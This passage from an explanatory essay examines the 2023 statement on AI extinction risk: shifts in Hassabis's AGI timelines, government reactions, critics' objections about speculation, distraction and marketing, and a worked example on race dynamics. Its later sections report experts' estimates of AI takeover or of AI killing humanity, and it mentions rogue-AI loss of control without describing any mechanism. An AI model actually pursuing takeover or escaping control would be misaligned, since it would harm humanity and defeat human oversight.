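| February 2024 | "Non-zero" | Possibly within ten years | Mowshowitz |
| December 2025 | "Non-zero" | In 5 to 10 years | TeamDay |
| May 2026 | "Huge uncertainty" about the future | About 2030, give or take a year | McDowell |

The latest date in Hassabis's range moved from about 2035 to 2031 in less than six months, while his description of the risk stayed vague. He still called himself "a cautious optimist" at Stanford.

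But that optimism depends on having enough time. In the July essay, Hassabis was confident that people could deal with the technical risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space", and he then wrote that "we aren't doing that". If he meant both statements literally, he should be more worried than in 2023, when he thought there might be ten years left for the research. He has not said that he now considers a catastrophe more likely.

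## How did critics and governments react, and do the objections hold?

Reporters presented the 2023 statement mainly as a warning from the heads of AI companies. Zahn's *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis first, followed later by the musician Grimes and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) also named Altman and Hassabis first among the notable signatories. Neither article mentioned Legg. Much of the criticism that followed was about company bosses and applies less well to the more than 100 AI professors who also signed, as Brauner and Chan pointed out in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023).

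People who already worried about extinction were delighted with the statement. Hendrycks told Roose that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". Supporters hoped the list of names would make the subject respectable. Some preferred the statement to the pause letter because a broad coalition could agree on one simple claim.

Others suspected the statement was a publicity stunt. Cheryl Rofer, a retired nuclear scientist, called it "a 'look at me' by software people", according to Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023).

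### What governments did with the sentence

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, reposted the statement almost at once and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this" (STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). His policy did not change that week. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, described the government as "keenly light touch", and its March plan still left AI to the existing regulators in each sector.

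On 12 June Sunak opened London Tech Week alongside Hassabis, who was advising the government on AI. When someone asked whether he believed in an existential risk, Sunak talked about jobs, misuse and systems with abilities their creators had not foreseen. He then acknowledged "very significant risks that some would call existential". Hughes reported in *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (2023) that by then Sunak wanted Britain to host a global AI regulator and was planning a summit for the autumn.

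António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told reporters the same day that the alarm was loudest from the developers, and that scientists and experts had described AI as a danger to humanity's existence "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He did not name the statement, but *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* (Massoud, 2023) connected his remarks with it. If he did mean the statement, he turned a comparison of priorities into a comparison of threats, as the Center for AI Safety's headline did.

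Two leaders quoted the sentence in full that autumn. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament on 13 September, then called for quick adoption of the EU's AI Act and for a global scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change (von der Leyen, 2023, *2023 State of the Union Address*). Sunak quoted it on 26 October as he announced a British AI Safety Institute to test new models (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of the risk. He also said that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, and that Britain would not "rush to regulate".

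It is much harder to show that the statement changed any policy. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021. Sunak had discussed "existential threats" with Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before the release, according to the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The £100 million taskforce that preceded the AI Safety Institute also existed by then.

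The statement's clearest effect was to give politicians a line to quote. It may well also have helped bring about the summit and the institute, since Sunak announced both after it was published and cited the developers' warnings as a reason for acting. But he had also met three of the most prominent signatories in person, and nobody can separate the statement's effect from that of the meeting.

### Is extinction too speculative to rank so high?

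Rofer thought the claim that AI posed an extinction risk was "BS" and that the "real, existing risks" were global warming and nuclear weapons. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google research group that merged with DeepMind, was milder in *Existential Risk?*, a letter in his newsletter. He agreed with the argument that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic, and recalled that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had raised similar fears about AI around a decade earlier. He conceded that this time prominent scientists shared the fear.

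Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, gave a fuller argument on the day of the release. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important. The world was still in a pandemic, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, but they suspected that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Hassabis described roughly that position to The Verge in 2023.

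The philosopher Huw Price has the best reply to the charge of speculation. In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), he argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after NASA officials resisted engineers' warnings about rubber seals in the cold. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100.

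Price suggested that the highest acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone was roughly the risk of a serious accident on a single commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry would have to be confident that the risk is lower than that, not just call it speculative.

But Price's threshold is for taking a risk seriously, and the signers went further by ranking AI risk with pandemics. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths. That might justify some research, but few people would give it the same priority as pandemics. To justify that priority by expected deaths among people now alive, a signer needs a probability thousands of times higher. Price noted that the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny", which is true of Hinton's, but Yann LeCun and other sceptics think those experts are wrong. So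 Price's argument is a reasonable case for paying attention to the risk, but whether it ranks with pandemics depends on whose judgement a reader trusts.

The complaint that the danger was not urgent is weaker now that Hassabis and Legg both think AGI is probably only a few years away. Even in 2023, a distant danger could have justified early work if the precautions would take years. Hendrycks made this point to reporters by comparing the signers to nuclear scientists who urged caution in the 1930s, before anyone had built a bomb.

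Lazar and colleagues also thought that "risks from AI" implied a rogue machine, and that a "rogue human" using AI was likely to do the same harm much sooner. This is a reasonable criticism of the way many people talk about extinction, but the statement's wording covers both dangers. The criticism also applies poorly to Hassabis, who warns about misuse at least as often as about loss of control.

### Does the warning distract from present harms?

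In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, objected that talk of doomsday let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Lazar and colleagues worried that governments and companies would use AI to deepen inequality and restrict freedom, and they doubted that anyone who neglected current problems would cope with future ones. Guterres gave a similar warning straight after his nuclear comparison, saying that generative AI "must not distract us" from the hate and lies already spreading online.

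Hendrycks replied that regulators could deal with the "urgent, ongoing harms" as well. Price agreed and added that decisions about AI today may limit people's choices later, so it makes little sense to govern the two kinds of risk separately. Still, time and money are limited, and researchers can test whether one worry crowds out another.

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

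Participants then rated different outcomes. In the first study, they rated what AI was capable of causing. This question could have mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so the researchers later asked separately about likelihood over ten years and about impact. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 people, US | Study 2: 3,000 people, US and UK | Study 3: 4,800 people, US |
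|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" here means after a correction for the number of hypotheses, since when many are tested, a few will look positive by luck. Existential headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risk but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harm. The critics' best evidence comes from the second study, where a drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The effect did not reappear in the third study, which was larger but included no British participants. In that study,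 people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that the public can worry about only one thing at a time. Hoes claimed only that the debate about long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present problems, as the University of Zurich reported. The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the 2023 debate went on for months. The experiments also could not show whom ministers invite to meetings or what research governments fund, which is closer to what *Nature*'s editors complained about.

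The editors' point had some support. The press did lead with executives, and the prime minister's meeting on 24 May was with three company heads. But that meeting came before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it. The politicians who quoted the statement also discussed other harms. Sunak's speech covered fraud, cyber-attacks and child abuse, and he wanted the new institute to study bias and misinformation too.

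### Do company leaders gain from the warning?

A technology that could end human life must be very powerful, so a warning about it can also advertise it. An opinion piece in *Undark* called doomsaying "great marketing." Two months before the statement, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Brian Merchant had accused Altman of using such warnings as marketing.

Company leaders might also gain from regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz speculated that the campaign was connected with AI executives' calls for new rules, and he complained that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque. The Los Angeles Times compared the executives' calls with those of Facebook and other social media companies, which had asked for regulation and then had a say when legislators wrote it. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests whose cost might ruin a start-up. Lazar and colleagues thought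 the industry leaders among the signers had proposed rules that would "further cement their power".

These accusations differ on regulation. *Nature*'s editors believed that the image of an all-powerful machine weakened the case for regulating the industry, while Kantrowitz suspected executives of using it to get regulation. Both could be right about a company that wants only the rules it has helped to write. But if seeking regulation and avoiding it both count as evidence of self-interest, the theory is very hard to test. Self-interest could also explain why Meta's leaders did not sign. Signing could have brought them the same publicity, but rules for powerful models might have hurt a company that was giving its models away.

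Legg's record is the best evidence that the worry was not invented for marketing. He raised the subject in 2009, before DeepMind existed, and again in his 2011 answers to Kruel, when the company was a year old and had nothing to sell to the public. DeepMind needed investors from the start, and a founder who took superintelligence seriously might have impressed some of them, so the 2011 interview was not completely free of commercial interest. But it is unlikely to have been meant to promote chatbots that Google released twelve years later.

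The professors who signed were not selling chatbots either. The Undark piece suggested that AI scientists benefit when the public thinks their work is important, and that extinction is easy to worry about because the response would consist of "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Some professors may have had such motives, but these are much weaker than a chief executive's.

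None of this settles what Hassabis's motives were. In May 2023 he was running a company that was racing OpenAI, and he has since proposed a standards body that would get most of its money from the industry. He could have been sincere and still have expected Google to benefit. Price dismisses attacks on the motives of people who give warnings as noise, unless those motives affect whether the advice is credible. Here they do, to some extent, because the 2023 statement contains no argument and readers can rely only on the signers' judgement. A commercial motive is a reason to give Hassabis's signature less weight, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

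The suspicion has not gone away. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios reported that many people saw this either as a disastrous communications mistake or as calculated "fear marketing" weeks before the company sold shares to the public. Since people can explain the remark either way, it is very weak evidence of motive.

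### Why do the signers keep building AGI?

PC Gamer made this objection in the headline *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry*. Lazar and colleagues made it more carefully, writing that if the signers believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders should "immediately shut down their data centres" and hand everything over to national governments.

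Hassabis did not believe that in 2023, so the demand as stated did not apply to him. It applies better now that he expects AGI within a few years and has said that people are not giving themselves the time they need to make it safe.

Hassabis gave his general answer on stage with Sunak two weeks after the release. He said that high uncertainty and a huge potential impact "either way" called for the precautionary principle, which to him meant to "proceed with exceptional care" and study the systems scientifically as they grew more powerful. People more often use that principle to argue for holding back. Lazar and colleagues also invoked it, to support institutions that would reduce present risks and prepare for new ones.

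The usual defence of building AGI anyway is that somebody will do it, so careful developers should be in front. Whether this holds depends on how much they speed up everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 20% if a careless company builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company joins the race and has an even chance of winning, the average risk falls from 20% to 15%. But a tighter race leaves every company less time for safety. If that raises both figures by half, to 30% and 15%, the average becomes 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. In this example, joining increases the risk if the tighter race raises both figures by more than a third.

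Both men have accepted part of the case against them. Legg has accepted that DeepMind probably sped up AI capabilities, and Hassabis that competition makes the dangers worse. Signing the statement while leading an AI company is not a contradiction, but the defence relies on the claims that Google DeepMind is more careful than its rivals and that it would use a lead to slow down. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

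Two former Google DeepMind employees issued their own public warnings in autumn 2026. Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had worked on AGI safety until he left in July, wrote on 14 September that AI had the potential to "kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out. He gave no probability. He thought people could still develop AI safely if they coordinated to avoid a "manic race between AI companies" and slowed down to a speed that society could handle (Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026)).

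At a summit on 23 October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at the company, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three. He called this an intuitive judgement with no formal model behind it. In September he had given about the same chance of an AI takeover, without a time limit, although a takeover need not kill everyone. Turner has said that he left after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so his resignation is not in itself evidence about extinction. He wants the leading companies to slow their largest training runs while smaller firms carry on (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*).

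Two former employees may not be typical of their colleagues, and alarmed people have more reason to speak out. But both know the work first-hand, and neither now has a Google product to promote. Their recommendation is also closer to Hassabis's position than to closing the data centres, since the standards body he proposed in July could also coordinate a slowdown. His plan needs the American government's support, but Reuters reported in September that President Trump had dismissed the AI industry's call for regulation as a "hoax".
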